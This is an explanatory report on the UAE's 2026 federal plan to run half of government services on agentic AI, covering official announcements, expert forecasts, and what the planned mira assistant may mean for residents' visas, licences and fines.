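# What the UAE's 2026 agentic AI government plan changes for residents' visas, licences and fines

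## What the UAE announced and what it has decided since

On 23 April 2026, the federal Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates, announced that half of the national government's sectors, services and operations would run on agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is artificial intelligence that takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out in other computer systems. For example, an AI agent, meaning a software system built on agentic AI, can renew an expiring identity card by filling in the form, submitting it and paying the fee, whereas a chatbot only explains how to renew it. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, likened such a system to an extra team member who carries out the tasks you assign.

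Foreign nationals make up the large majority of the UAE's population. Those who live there on a residence visa, which expires, are called residents to distinguish them from Emirati citizens. Citizens and residents must both hold an Emirates ID, the national identity card, which also expires. Residents who drive must keep their driving licence current and sometimes have traffic fines to pay. Those who run a business must keep their trade licence (the permit to trade) current.

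Residents deal with the federal government for some transactions and with an emirate's government for others. The constitution gives the federation responsibility for nationality, passports, residence and immigration, and leaves to the emirates whatever it does not assign. The Emirates ID is therefore a federal service, issued by the Federal Authority for Identity, Citizenship, Customs and Port Security (ICP). The ICP also handles residence visas, except in Dubai, where the General Directorate of Residency and Foreigners Affairs (GDRFA Dubai) handles them. A trade licence for a shop in Ajman is an emirate service, as are many driving licences and traffic fines.

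The 50% target covers only ministries and federal entities. The emirates have their own programmes and timetables. In October 2026 the Dubai Future Foundation, a Dubai government body, began a programme to assess hundreds of possible uses of agentic AI across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). Dubai residents may therefore deal with AI agents from both the federal and Dubai governments.

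People use UAE Pass, the national digital identity app, to log in to both federal and emirate services and to sign documents. An agent that files an application for someone has to establish who that person is, and the government already has UAE Pass for that purpose.

### The April announcement

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's Prime Minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the plan after chairing the Cabinet, and presented it as a directive of the President, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. According to Dubai Media Office's official account, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he said the government would move to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" and that AI models could already run a series of actions without human intervention. Two years from the announcement is April 2028.

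Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a Vice President and Deputy Prime Minister, oversees the project, and Al Gergawi chairs the taskforce that runs it. Over the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on how well they adopt the change, how quickly they put the new standards into practice and how well they use AI tools. None of the criteria Sheikh Mohammed listed covers how often the new systems decide a case correctly. However, the same announcement promises a phased rollout, with continuous assessment of performance and impact before each expansion.

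At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved policies on sharing data between authorities and a common code for federal services. It did not name any service that an agent would take over, so a resident reading the announcement in April could not tell whether the plan would affect visa renewals.

It seems the government had not settled that yet either. On 12 May Al Gergawi briefed Sheikh Mohammed on progress, and Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) described a team still identifying the requirements and mechanisms for reaching 50%.

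### The phase-one list and the training programme

On 18 May, the Cabinet approved the list of federal services to move to agentic AI in phase one, the first decision that directly affects residents. The list has four categories: citizens' services, residents' services, business sector services and general public services. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, Sheikh Mohammed spoke of service bundles for citizens, residents, businesses and investors.

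The government does not appear to have published the list of services in phase one. Its statement of 18 May gives the four categories but no services within them, and its June and September accounts of the project do not provide the list either. Residents therefore know that phase one includes some of the services they use, but they have no official list to check for a particular service.

The Cabinet did not explain how it had chosen, either. The nearest thing to published criteria comes from a government workshop the following month, which Zawya reported. Officials there discussed how to rank operations for conversion:

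- how many transactions an operation handles each year, how often it recurs, and how many people it serves and of what kind;
- how ready it is, judged by whether its procedures are clear and written down, whether up-to-date data exist and how much of it already runs automatically;
- what the change would do for service quality, cost and customer satisfaction.

On those criteria, a routine residence visa renewal looks like a strong candidate because it is frequent, standardised and based largely on data the government already holds. A contested fine or an unusual family visa would score worse, because the officer has to weigh facts that can't be looked up in a database. But this is an inference from criteria that officials discussed a month after the Cabinet had approved its list, so it can't show what is on the list.

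Also on 18 May the Cabinet approved a programme to train 80,000 employees in agentic AI. By Al Gergawi's count that is the entire federal workforce, from ministers to new joiners. The programme sorts staff into five groups: leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and people who will train others. Each ministry or authority has a team, led by its minister or head, that sets targets and measures the conversion. Two days later Al Gergawi said that training would count towards promotions, appointments and performance reviews, and that the trained staff should have the productive capacity of 800,000, as Aletihad reported. He did not say how the government would measure a tenfold gain.

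The government was still developing the training in late November, when it signed up nine technology companies to help, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and the Emirati firm Presight, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026).

### The first four agents

On 20 May, at a retreat in Abu Dhabi for more than 400 ministers and officials, the government launched its first four AI agents. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes what each one does.

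| Agent | What it does | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Streamlines the steps by which the government buys goods and services | Procurement teams |
| Tax auditing | Helps to verify data and review tax files | Tax auditors |
| Customer happiness | Finds information quickly for staff who answer the public | Customer service staff |
| Technical support | Manages IT services and helps to fix faults | IT teams |

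None of the four agents handles visas, licences or fines. The customer happiness agent comes closest to the public, but residents still talk to a human employee, who uses the agent to get answers faster. A resident who owns a company might notice the effects of the tax agent in an audit. As the government describes them, all four help employees do their existing work, which is some way short of the autonomous execution Sheikh Mohammed promised in April. Starting inside the government is sensible, though, because a procurement agent's mistake does not leave a family with an expired visa.

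### The 90-day task

In June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs brought more than 300 officials from 50 federal entities to a workshop in Dubai and told each entity to choose one service or operation and launch it with agentic AI within 90 days.

Zawya set out the three phases. In the exploration phase, the entity selects its service or operation. In the design phase, it works out the new journey, the sequence of steps from application to result. In the implementation planning phase, it defines what the application requires and draws up initial execution plans. The official account does not explain how the task ends in a launch when its final phase produces a plan. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* took the assignment to mean that every entity would launch at least one AI-enabled service or operation after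 going through the phases. Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment* said more cautiously that each entity had 90 days to select, design and begin implementing one.

The rules did not require any entity to pick a service that residents use. Entities could choose either a service, which members of the public apply for, or an operation, which can be wholly internal. The workshop identified ten areas of internal work to convert, including human resources, procurement, legislative affairs, internal audit and building maintenance. An authority could therefore complete its task with an agent that sorts its own staff's leave requests.

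The outcome of the 90 days is only partly known. On 9 September, at about the time the period was due to end, the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development met under Sheikh Mansour and discussed the results of the project's first phase. According to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), that phase consisted of building skills, surveying and assessing the government's services, operations and tasks, and setting priorities. The council also reviewed the projects that ministries and federal entities had submitted, which were to launch "in the coming phase". The official account of the meeting does not mention the 90-day task by name, give a figure for launches or list the projects.

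Most likely, by early September most entities had chosen a project and had a plan, and the launches had either been delayed or never been due that soon. Middle East AI News similarly interpreted the meeting as clearing the project to move into implementation. Some entities may have launched something without publicity. Residents can't tell from the 90-day task whether an agent already handles a given service.

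In June, two central bodies that do not issue visas, licences or fines set themselves a higher target. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each committed to converting 75% of their operations and services to agentic AI within two years.

### August to November

In August, more than 100 officials attended a workshop to launch the project's strategic track, which applies AI to policy-making, forecasting and measuring government performance. Its guiding principle was "human leads, AI enables", according to Aletihad's *UAE federal government officials attend agentic AI conversion workshop* (2026). In April the Prime Minister had spoken of systems that act without human intervention. The two statements may be compatible, since the principle came from a workshop on policy and the April remark described what AI models can do in general. However, officials have not said publicly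 which one applies to decisions on individual applications.

On 25 November, seven months into the two years, the Cabinet approved the project's first full strategy. It also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal entities will build and run their agents, and told all of them to connect their services to mira, the federal AI assistant due to open to the public in March 2027. The strategy adds several targets to the original 50%, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026): at least 90% of the agentic AI models and systems in use should be within secure government infrastructure, the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies should fall by at least half, and the quality and accuracy of government outputs should improve by 90%. In May, Al Gergawi had already told the retreat that the project's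 strategy and governance team would improve the accuracy and quality of decisions by 100%, Aletihad reported. The government has not published a starting error rate, so nobody outside it can check either improvement.

### What the 50% is a percentage of

The headline target has the same problem, and its wording has changed as the project has gone on.

| Date in 2026 | What half of the government's work means | Reported by |
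|---|---|---|
| 23 April | "sectors, services, and operations"; elsewhere in the same text, "sectors and services" | Dubai Media Office |
| 12 May | "sectors and services"; later in the same text, "processes and services" | Dubai Protocol |
| 18 May | "services and operations", now "at least" half | Dubai Media Office |
| 9 August | "operations, services and tasks" | Aletihad |
| 25 November | "operations, services and procedures" | Gulf News |

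Some of this is surely loose drafting, and translation from Arabic may explain more of it. The most substantive change is that the word "sectors" was dropped. Converting half of all sectors could mean converting health or immigration entirely and leaving another field as it was, while converting half of all services and operations spreads the change across every ministry.

None of these official texts states what the 50% is a percentage of. In September the Cabinet reviewed digital results for 2025, when federal entities completed more than 308 million digital transactions across 1,633 digital services, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. Either figure could serve as the base, but the Cabinet did not connect them to the target, and they would lead to very different programmes. If the government counts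 services, it has to convert about 817 of them, and a permit that a dozen companies request each year weighs as much as an Emirates ID renewal. If it counts transactions, converting a small number of very busy services might be enough, and visa and identity card renewals would probably be among the first to change. A count of tasks or procedures would need an inventory that the government has not made public.

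Al Gergawi came closest to a usable definition in his speech at the May retreat, when he gave one team a target of half of institutional operations and another a target of half of government services. If the split holds, the government cannot meet its target by automating payroll and procurement but not the public's applications. The November strategy again groups operations, services and procedures in a single phrase, without specifying whether each has to reach half.

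The deadline is also slightly uncertain. In October Omar Al Olama, the minister responsible for AI, spoke of delivering half of federal services through AI agents over the coming two years, according to a report in the Arabic-language newspaper Emarat Al Youm (خليل, 2026, *عمر العلماء*). Two years from then would be October 2028, six months later than the April announcement implies, though he may only have been repeating the familiar two-year phrase.

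It is also unclear what the government will count as converted. In April the project aimed at "autonomous Agentic AI models", but by November the aim was a transition to models "supported by" agentic AI, which is a much easier standard to meet. For example, an employee might use the customer happiness agent to answer a resident's phone call about a visa, then process the renewal by hand. The government could plausibly count that service towards the 50% under the November wording, even though it has hardly changed by the April standard.

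## What newspapers, officials and experts told residents to expect

The April announcement did not name any services that residents use, so newspapers supplied the examples. Gulf News published Justin Varghese's *Agentic AI is coming to UAE government services*, and Khaleej Times published *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services*, which relies on seven outside experts. Neither newspaper quoted an official about a particular transaction.

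On the day of the announcement, Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) kept to the official statement and did not mention visas or licences. The later explainer added both. WebEngage, a marketing software company, reposted the explainer's full text on its website under the byline "Hetarth". Hetarth Patel is a WebEngage vice president and one of the seven experts. GCC AI Research, a site that lists AI news from the Gulf, credits the explainer to Khaleej Times.

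### Gulf News: one request instead of several screens

Varghese, the newspaper's personal finance editor, took visa renewal as his main example. Today the resident logs in, finds the right service, uploads documents, fills in forms and tracks the request, sometimes across several portals. He forecast that the resident would ask once, and the system would check eligibility, retrieve existing records, flag missing documents, submit the application, pay and send updates.

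He applied the same idea to renewing an Emirates ID or a driving licence, paying traffic fines and registering a business. A resident who changes jobs could have their visa and Emirates ID updated without separate applications. Companies' renewals and reporting could be handled automatically using data the government already holds.

These are Varghese's own forecasts, and he mostly wrote "could", although the headline uses "will". He has no software to sell, but he cited no plan from any authority. His account of the technology is reasonable, since AI agents can already fill in forms and make payments. But in April he could not know which authorities would let an agent do so, or for which services.

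His examples also mix federal and emirate services. He wrote that residents would no longer need to know which government entity handles which service, because the system would route everything. But a federal programme cannot by itself deliver a trade licence that an emirate issues.

### Khaleej Times: a renewal that starts by itself

The Khaleej Times experts went further and described proactive services, which the government starts before the person applies. Jessica Constantinidis of ServiceNow said that "your residency renewal is initiated before you remember it's due". Sumeet Agrawal of Informatica described an "invisible government" that anticipates business licensing and residency renewals and carries them out in the background.

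The view of Karan Gupta, of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, was closer to Varghese's. He said an AI agent could handle a trade licence, a visa renewal or a healthcare booking in a single session at any hour. The person would still have to start the session.

Who starts the process matters a great deal to residents. A resident's request shows that they want the visa. If an agent acts before receiving one, it has to check whether the resident still has the job, intends to stay and agrees to pay, since someone about to leave the country does not want a renewal.

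Officials have promised proactive services in general terms since April. But when they presented mira in November, Al Gergawi said people need only explain what they want to start a transaction, according to the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan. In the same speech he spoke of a government that anticipates people's needs, so he did not rule out proactive services. For now, the federal assistant looks more like Varghese's forecast than Constantinidis's.

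The clearest examples of renewals that start without an application come from individual emirates. Ajman's system identifies when a trade licence is due for renewal and renews it before the business applies, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Ajman becomes the first UAE government to deploy agentic AI*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's AI-Native Governance* reports that the AutoGov function of TAMM, Abu Dhabi's app for public services, can renew certain documents automatically.

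The Khaleej Times explainer included two examples from Vasudha Khandeparkar, whom it described as a senior AI expert without naming an employer. Someone building a villa now deals with the developer's guidelines, the municipality, utilities and several consultants. Khandeparkar expected AI to handle much of this in the background and to tell the owner at the start whether the design complies, how long approval will take and where delays are likely. In the other example, parents choosing a school could get a shortlist based on location, fees, official ratings and available places.

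The utility Khandeparkar mentioned, DEWA, and the school regulator, KHDA, belong to the Dubai government, so the federal target covers neither. Choosing a school is also hardly a government transaction. A shortlist helps parents search, but they still have to choose and apply. A list of free places is only useful if schools keep it up to date.

### What the experts' employers sell

Six of the seven experts work for firms that sell the kind of software or advice such a project needs, and several described a future that resembles their employers' products.

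Constantinidis of ServiceNow forecast a single point of contact with "all agencies coordinated behind the scenes". ServiceNow sells software that moves tasks between departments, and tools to run and supervise AI agents. Before a Dubai technology fair in October 2025, ServiceNow (2025) reported closer work with several government entities in the region. Agrawal, who according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East manages Informatica's products for connecting applications and building AI agents, forecast a government whose connected systems act by themselves. Patel of WebEngage, which sells software for communicating with customers, predicted a network of agents handling approvals, compliance checks, fraud detection and communication with citizens.

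The other three firms are Dataiku, which sells a platform for building AI systems; Illumio, which sells cybersecurity; and EY-Parthenon, which sells strategy advice. None of the six named a service where an agent would do badly, and vendors have little reason to dwell on such services. Their forecasts could still be right despite their commercial interest, since people who build these systems know what the systems can do.

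Readers of later versions could not take these interests into account. SceneNow's *AI to Power Half of UAE Government Services Within Two Years* repeats the forecasts about residency renewals, trade licences and healthcare bookings, but attributes them only to "industry specialists" and "experts". GCC AI Research's summary of the Khaleej Times article shortens the deadline from two years to one.

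### The promised transactions compared with official statements

The table compares each forecast with the nearest match in the federal announcements of 23 April, 18 May and 23 November. The November details come from Saseendran (2026), *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*, and Al Bayan's report of the same event.

| Transaction | Forecast | Who made it, and what the employer sells | Nearest federal statement |
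|---|---|---|---|
| Residence visa renewal | One request, or a renewal that starts by itself | Varghese (journalist); Constantinidis (ServiceNow, workflow software and AI agents); Agrawal (Informatica, data software and AI agents); Gupta (EY-Parthenon, consulting) | November: residency services among the first on mira |
| Emirates ID renewal | One request | Varghese | November: identity documents among the first on mira |
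| Visa and Emirates ID changes after a new job | No separate applications | Varghese | Job changes not named, though residency and identity documents are |
| Driving licence renewal | One request | Varghese | None |
| Traffic fines | Payment through one request | Varghese | None |
| Business registration and trade licences | Approval within minutes, or renewal in the background | Varghese; Agrawal; Gupta | May: "Business Sector Services", with no service named |
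| Healthcare bookings | One session, at any hour | Gupta | November: healthcare among the first on mira; Sheikh Mohammed's example was a patient following up appointments |
| Villa permits | Checks in the background, delays known in advance | Khandeparkar (no employer named) | None |
| School choice | A shortlist matched to the family | Khandeparkar | November: education among the first on mira, but the example was a parent asking about a child's progress at a government school |

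Officials took seven months to name any of these transactions, and then mostly named groups of services. These groups match the forecasts about visas, identity cards and healthcare fairly well. The gaps are mainly in areas where the emirates do much of the work, such as trade licences, building permits and many traffic fines. Federal officials aim to have all their services on mira by the end of 2027, including any missing from the first group.

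The emirates have their own measures to address some of these gaps. Dubai, for example, has ordered its government entities to put all services for individuals and businesses on one platform within a year, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed directs Dubai government entities to integrate*. Dubai also approved 93 AI agents in November, Saseendran (2026) reported in *Dubai launches "City AI Agent" to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*.

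A match in the table confirms the subject of a forecast but not its details. For example, officials have said that residency services will be on mira, but not that a renewal will start without a request or finish within minutes.

### "From days to minutes"

Varghese wrote that visa renewals and business registrations could take minutes instead of days because the system would handle checks and approvals instantly. In Khaleej Times, Sid Bhatia of Dataiku predicted the same reduction for government services generally. Neither gave a current processing time for any service or any trial results.

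Gupta makes the best argument for the claim. He said agentic AI removes "human bandwidth" as the bottleneck because it works around the clock, applies policy consistently and compares data across departments in real time. If an application spends most of its time waiting for an employee to open it, software that opens it at once could save nearly all of that time.

Processing times can fall from "days to minutes" only if the AI agent can also approve applications, at least in simple cases, and officials have yet to confirm that it will. If an officer has to sign off each case, the prepared file joins a new queue and the resident may still wait for days. Software also cannot speed up steps that happen in person, such as the medical test that many visa renewals require.

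The November strategy's far more modest target is to cut the time operations take by at least half. Halving the time would reduce a three-day service to a day and a half, while finishing it in ten minutes would require a 99.8% cut. Some services could improve by much more than half, and simple renewals are good candidates, but the government has not committed to finishing services in minutes.

### What experts added in May

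In late May, Aletihad published *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (Ibrahim, 2026), in which five experts discussed what would come next. Jad Haddad of the consultancy Oliver Wyman gave the most useful answer because he explained which services would change first. He expected these to be services with many applications and documents, clear rules and several government entities involved, and listed immigration, licensing, permits, procurement and healthcare administration as likely early uses. The government had already launched its procurement agent four days before the article appeared.

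Khandeparkar told Ibrahim that an agent could take over validating documents, checking eligibility, triggering approvals and passing applications between departments. Patel said that starting a business could set off licensing, compliance checks, bank paperwork, visa steps and renewal reminders through a single interface. Banks as well as government entities would have to take part, and no federal announcement has described such a service.

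The other two interviewees spoke mostly about institutions and markets. Lisa Lyons of Mercer, which advises employers on their workforces, said agentic AI would spread only where institutions rethink roles and how they make decisions. Abhay Pandey of MAST Consulting Group expected start-ups, cybersecurity providers and system integrators to get work.

On 29 May, The National published the views of two academics and of company executives. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thought that within a decade or sooner citizens could have a personal AI concierge that would renew a driving licence or change a healthcare programme when asked. Six months later the UAE announced a very similar assistant for March 2027. Daley also expected that within a year or two AI agents would be able to do any task a person does at a computer, so he presumably thought governments would change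 more slowly than the technology.

Xavier Fresquet of Sorbonne University Abu Dhabi expected a system that would detect a new job or a family event and coordinate the departments involved. Amr Kamel, chief executive of Microsoft UAE, had in mind a smaller improvement, a permit application that identifies missing documents before the person submits it. This may be the most dependable benefit, because it helps people avoid a rejected application without requiring the agent to decide anything.

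The National reported that Presight, an Abu Dhabi AI company, says it processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government. The newspaper did not report what counts as a decision. Thomas Pramotedham, Presight's chief executive, talked about document processing, patient flows, ambulance routing and simulations for managing cities, so the figure may include many small automated steps.

A rough comparison supports that reading. Two million decisions a day is 730 million a year, while federal entities completed about 308 million digital transactions in all of 2025. The two figures do not cover the same activity, because Presight also works for Abu Dhabi's government. Even so, most of these decisions are unlikely to be rulings on residents' applications, and the number is poor evidence that AI already approves visas or licences.

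Microsoft and Presight have since gained a direct stake in the project. In November, according to Al Bayan, both joined the 17 partners of FedAI and signed up to help train federal staff. None of the six firms behind the Khaleej Times forecasts is a partner in either, though the government calls the 17 a first group.

### The cautions, and how officials have responded

Each article also contained warnings. In Khaleej Times, Sam Tayan of Illumio said that "visibility and control" would become more important because agents would make government systems more connected and have them exchange data faster, across more sources and applications. Illumio sells tools for that, but his point is sound because an attacker who takes over an agent with access to visa, identity and payment systems could do more damage than one who breaks into a single database. ServiceNow's executives have made a similar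 argument for their own product. Fortune (2026) reported that at the company's conference in May, Amit Zavery compared unsupervised AI agents to aircraft flying without air traffic control.

Patel said residents would expect to know how decisions are made and how the government handles their data, and to be able to reach a human when necessary. Raymond Khoury of the consultancy Arthur D Little told The National that, to keep the public's confidence, the government should give some tasks to agents and rely more on people for others. He also called for legal guidelines and strong cybersecurity. Khandeparkar told Aletihad that even effective systems need human oversight, because employees know the unusual cases that AI may miss.

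Varghese ended his explainer by asking where humans should still intervene if an AI system can act for you, and how decisions should be reviewed when something goes wrong. In August, Deloitte consultants stressed human oversight in Al Hammadi's *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*. On 30 November, a week after mira's unveiling, Aisha Bin Bishr (2026) argued in *Mira is a milestone* that people must control their AI agents. She formerly ran Smart Dubai, the office behind much of that city's digital government.

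Officials have partly addressed these concerns, though not in direct response to the articles. The Cabinet had already approved a data-sharing policy in April, under which authorities collect information once and reuse it securely. Dubai Media Office's text includes a promise to safeguard privacy, but it also extends data sharing to local governments and the private sector. Residents would need to fill in fewer forms, but more organisations could hold or see the same information.

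A design guide for government entities comes closest to explaining how residents can reach a human. UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), a page on the official portal dated 2 September, summarises it. Under the guide, assistants should carry out only authorised actions, protect users' privacy and provide human support "when needed". The summary does not specify who decides when it is needed, and the full guide is available only in Arabic, which many foreign residents do not read.

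In October Al Olama, the AI minister, said the government puts people's safety and quality of life first, خليل reported. This statement of priorities does not specify whom a resident should contact if an AI agent wrongly refuses a visa renewal, or whether a person will review the case.

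## The federal assistant mira, due in March 2027

Mira is the part of the federal plan that residents are most likely to use. Sheikh Mohammed unveiled it on 23 November 2026 at Expo City Dubai, in front of about 1,000 senior federal officials. Al Bayan quotes him describing a personal assistant on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor that serves as a single interface for all government services. People will ask for a service in simple language, and mira will carry it out.

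He said mira would recognise the user, supply official documents, coordinate with the authorities involved and work at any hour. He gave five examples: a parent asking how a child is doing at a government school, a patient following up appointments and talking to a doctor by phone, an investor renewing contracts, a pensioner asking about payments, and a citizen renewing a passport or identity card. None was a foreign resident renewing a visa, the example newspapers used most in April. But at the same event, Mohamed bin Taliah, the assistant minister who leads the project's work on public services, named residency among the first services, Saseendran reported.

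The public cannot use mira yet, so officials' descriptions are the only evidence of how it will work.

### A request from start to finish

The launch included only an outline of the steps. The government's design guide for agentic services has more detail. According to Al Bayan, the National Committee for Agentic AI introduced the guide to federal ministries and authorities in August. It covers AI assistants in general and came out three months before the launch, but bin Taliah presented both, and the sequence of steps is much the same.

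A resident whose visa expires next month could open mira and explain the problem in their own language. *UAE unveils 'Mira', first AI assistant, to speed up government services*, from TAG 91.1, a Dubai radio station for Filipino listeners, mentions English, Arabic and Tagalog. Officials do not appear to have published the full list of languages. Under the guide, an assistant should understand what the person means before it starts any procedure.

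Mira then identifies the right service. Bin Taliah said users would no longer need to remember which authority provides a service or what it requires. This saves some searching for a simple visa renewal. It should help more when a request involves several authorities, since people often don't know what order to approach them in.

Next, mira will draw on information that government entities already hold, and prepare and present the necessary documents for the user, Saseendran reported. Under a stricter rule in the guide, an assistant should not ask for any information or document the person has already given to any government entity. For a visa renewal, that could remove the need to upload a copy of an Emirates ID, but the resident would still have to provide anything the government has never received, such as a new passport from their home country. Officials have not specified which records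 mira may open, or whether it will ask permission first.

The launch text lists reviewing data and confirming requests among the steps mira will help with. Residents will most likely check what mira has filled in, then approve it. This lets them notice an old passport number or a former employer before the application is submitted.

The government has not explained whether a spoken "yes" will be enough to confirm a request or whether some requests will need a signature through UAE Pass. According to the launch text, the steps will follow the requirements of each service, so confirmation may vary. It matters more for renewing a visa, which commits the resident to a fee, than for asking for a child's test scores.

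Mira then submits the application through government systems and coordinates with the other authorities. Under the guide, it should follow the request until it is complete and tell the user what has been done and what still needs their attention. For example, if a renewal requires a medical test, the assistant should tell the resident before the application stalls.

### Who makes the final decision

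After mira submits the application, an employee or a computer system has to approve or refuse it. Officials have not said which.

On its official portal, the UAE Government (2026) describes a framework that enables AI systems to "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks". It also explains there that agentic AI can decide which steps a request needs. "Decisions" could therefore mean choosing those steps or choosing who may stay in the country, which is a much greater power.

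The August principle of "human leads, AI enables" was meant for policy-making, and Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* commented that using agentic AI in executive decisions may well test the principle even there. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) reports an emphasis on keeping humans at the centre, but also describes systems that carry out long tasks with limited human intervention. That emphasis does not necessarily mean that a person will read each application.

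El-Sayed Bakhit, a professor of media at Zayed University, told Al Bayan he expected mira to give employees more time for complicated transactions and cases that need professional judgement. Saleh Al Hamouri of the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government told the newspaper that mira would take over many routine tasks, leaving staff with complex decisions, exceptional cases and oversight.

Neither speaks for an immigration authority, but their arrangement is probably the most likely one. Software would approve a renewal when all the records match, and an officer would review the other cases. Residents would then need to know which cases go to an officer, but no authority has published a rule. A recent change of employer might count, or a name spelled differently in two documents.

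### The first services and the schedule

Mira will start in March 2027 with a priority group of services covering residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. Officials plan to add all other UAE government services in phases by the end of 2027.

They have not published a service-by-service list. TAG 91.1's report of the launch has the fullest description, which the table combines with Sheikh Mohammed's examples.

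| Service | What mira is expected to do | Due in the first phase? |
|---|---|---|
| Residence visas | Help with renewals | Yes |
| Emirates ID | Answer questions and help to complete documentation within 24 hours | Yes |
| Emirati passports | Renew in one step instead of four, and in two minutes instead of five | Yes |
| Education | Show test scores and absences, and arrange appointments with teachers | Yes |
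| Healthcare | Follow up appointments and test results | Yes |
| Work permits and employment contracts | Help business owners with permits, contracts, renewals and their targets for hiring citizens | Unclear |
| Pensions | Answer questions about payments | Unclear |
| Investors' contracts | Renew them | Unclear |
| Driving licences, trade licences and fines | No description published | Not named |

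The published list therefore omits three of the transactions that newspapers discussed most. A business owner may be able to use mira for an employee's work permit but still have to renew the company's trade licence elsewhere. The contracts in Sheikh Mohammed's investor example could be of several kinds, and nothing suggests he meant trade licences.

The passport service is only for Emiratis, because foreign residents get their passports from their own countries. The education service may not cover the many foreign residents' children who attend private schools. Sheikh Mohammed's example was a government school, and officials have not said whether mira will show private school pupils' results.

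The time savings are hard to interpret. Two minutes is too short for an officer to examine a passport renewal application and a printer to produce the passport, so the figure probably measures how long the applicant spends on the request. The present service is already quick by that measure, at five minutes, and mira would save the applicant three.

Sultan Al Jaber, the industry minister, made a much larger claim at the launch. TAG 91.1 reports him saying that 15 services had become one step, which cut the time from five days to five minutes and saved employees 14,600 working hours. This is the closest an official has come to the "days to minutes" that newspapers forecast in April. The report does not name the 15 services, and Al Jaber may have meant his own ministry's services for manufacturers, so the figure is no guide to how long a visa will take. The hours saved are also modest, equal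 to the work of about seven full-time employees in a federal workforce of 80,000 if they cover a year.

All services are supposed to be on mira by December 2027, but only half of the government's work has to run on agentic AI by April 2028. The two targets are compatible if a service can be added to mira without changing how the authority processes applications. In that case, residents could find some services easier to apply for but wait just as long.

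### Whether "all" includes the emirates' services

The phrase "all UAE government services" probably does not cover a driver's licence in Dubai or a shopkeeper's in Ajman. In official usage, "UAE Government" normally means the federal government. Sheikh Mohammed was addressing federal officials, and the Cabinet's order of 25 November to connect services to mira applied to federal entities.

Some evidence supports a broader reading. Al Hamouri said mira would make it easier to link federal and local services, and the data-sharing policy approved in April covers local governments. But Al Hamouri was describing an expected benefit, and permission to share data does not require Ajman to offer its trade licences through a federal assistant.

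Including the emirates would also make the task much larger. Abu Dhabi's TAMM has more than 1,200 services and the DubaiNow app has 380, according to Bin Bishr's article. The total is nearly 1,600, almost as many as all federal entities reported for 2025, although the counts may overlap. Both apps already let residents pay bills and renew vehicle registrations, so the two emirates have less need for a federal replacement.

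Where someone lives could matter even within the first group. Rashid Al Ali of Emirates Health Services, a federal healthcare provider, told Al Bayan that people would be able to access health services and track appointments through mira. Dubai and Abu Dhabi have their own health authorities, so a patient at a public hospital in either city may not see their appointments on mira in March. Similarly, officials do not appear to have confirmed that GDRFA Dubai's visa renewals will be on mira at launch.

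Residents should expect to keep using an emirate's own app for its services until that emirate announces a connection to mira. The end-of-2027 promise should cover any driving licence or fine that a federal body handles.

Sheikh Mohammed included visitors among mira's users, but the services named for the first phase are mainly for people who live in the country.

### The records that mira depends on

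Mira can fill in a form only if the government already holds the answers and its authorities agree on which version is correct. A resident's employer, for example, may appear in both a visa file and a work permit. If the two records differ, an AI agent needs a rule for choosing between them.

Two policies that the Cabinet approved in April are meant to solve this problem. The first, the government services digital records policy, makes digital records the official source of core data. It also provides for a guide to the records and continuous checks on their quality, according to Dubai Media Office. This policy should let mira identify the correct employer. The second, the collect-once data-sharing policy, should let mira fetch that information from the authority that holds it.

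The sharing policy extends to the private sector, so it might include an insurer's confirmation that a resident has health cover, though the Cabinet did not name any industry. If a company does not share its data, the resident will presumably still have to supply the document.

If data is collected once and every service copies the same official record, a misspelled name or wrong date of birth will reach all of them. Typing the same details into many forms, as people do now, is tedious but gives them many chances to correct a mistake. Data quality checks should catch some errors, such as an impossible date, but are less likely to catch a plausible error that only the person concerned would recognise. The Cabinet's summary of the policies does not explain how a resident can have an official record corrected.

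The plan doesn't set a deadline for every authority to have its records in order. Mira's schedule creates one in practice, because residency and identity records have to be reliable by March 2027.

At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a third document, a guide for federal digital projects. It encourages authorities to reuse digital identity and wallets instead of building their own, and to run pilots before committing to large systems. A single login and shared wallets would make it easier for one assistant to act across many authorities.

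### What the design guide requires

Bin Taliah told federal service teams in August that people want a result, not a series of procedures. He said the real change was moving the burden of completing a service from the user to the government. The guide turns this into rules for service design teams. The state news agency's account, published in Al Bayan, covers the main rules in more detail than the portal's English summary.

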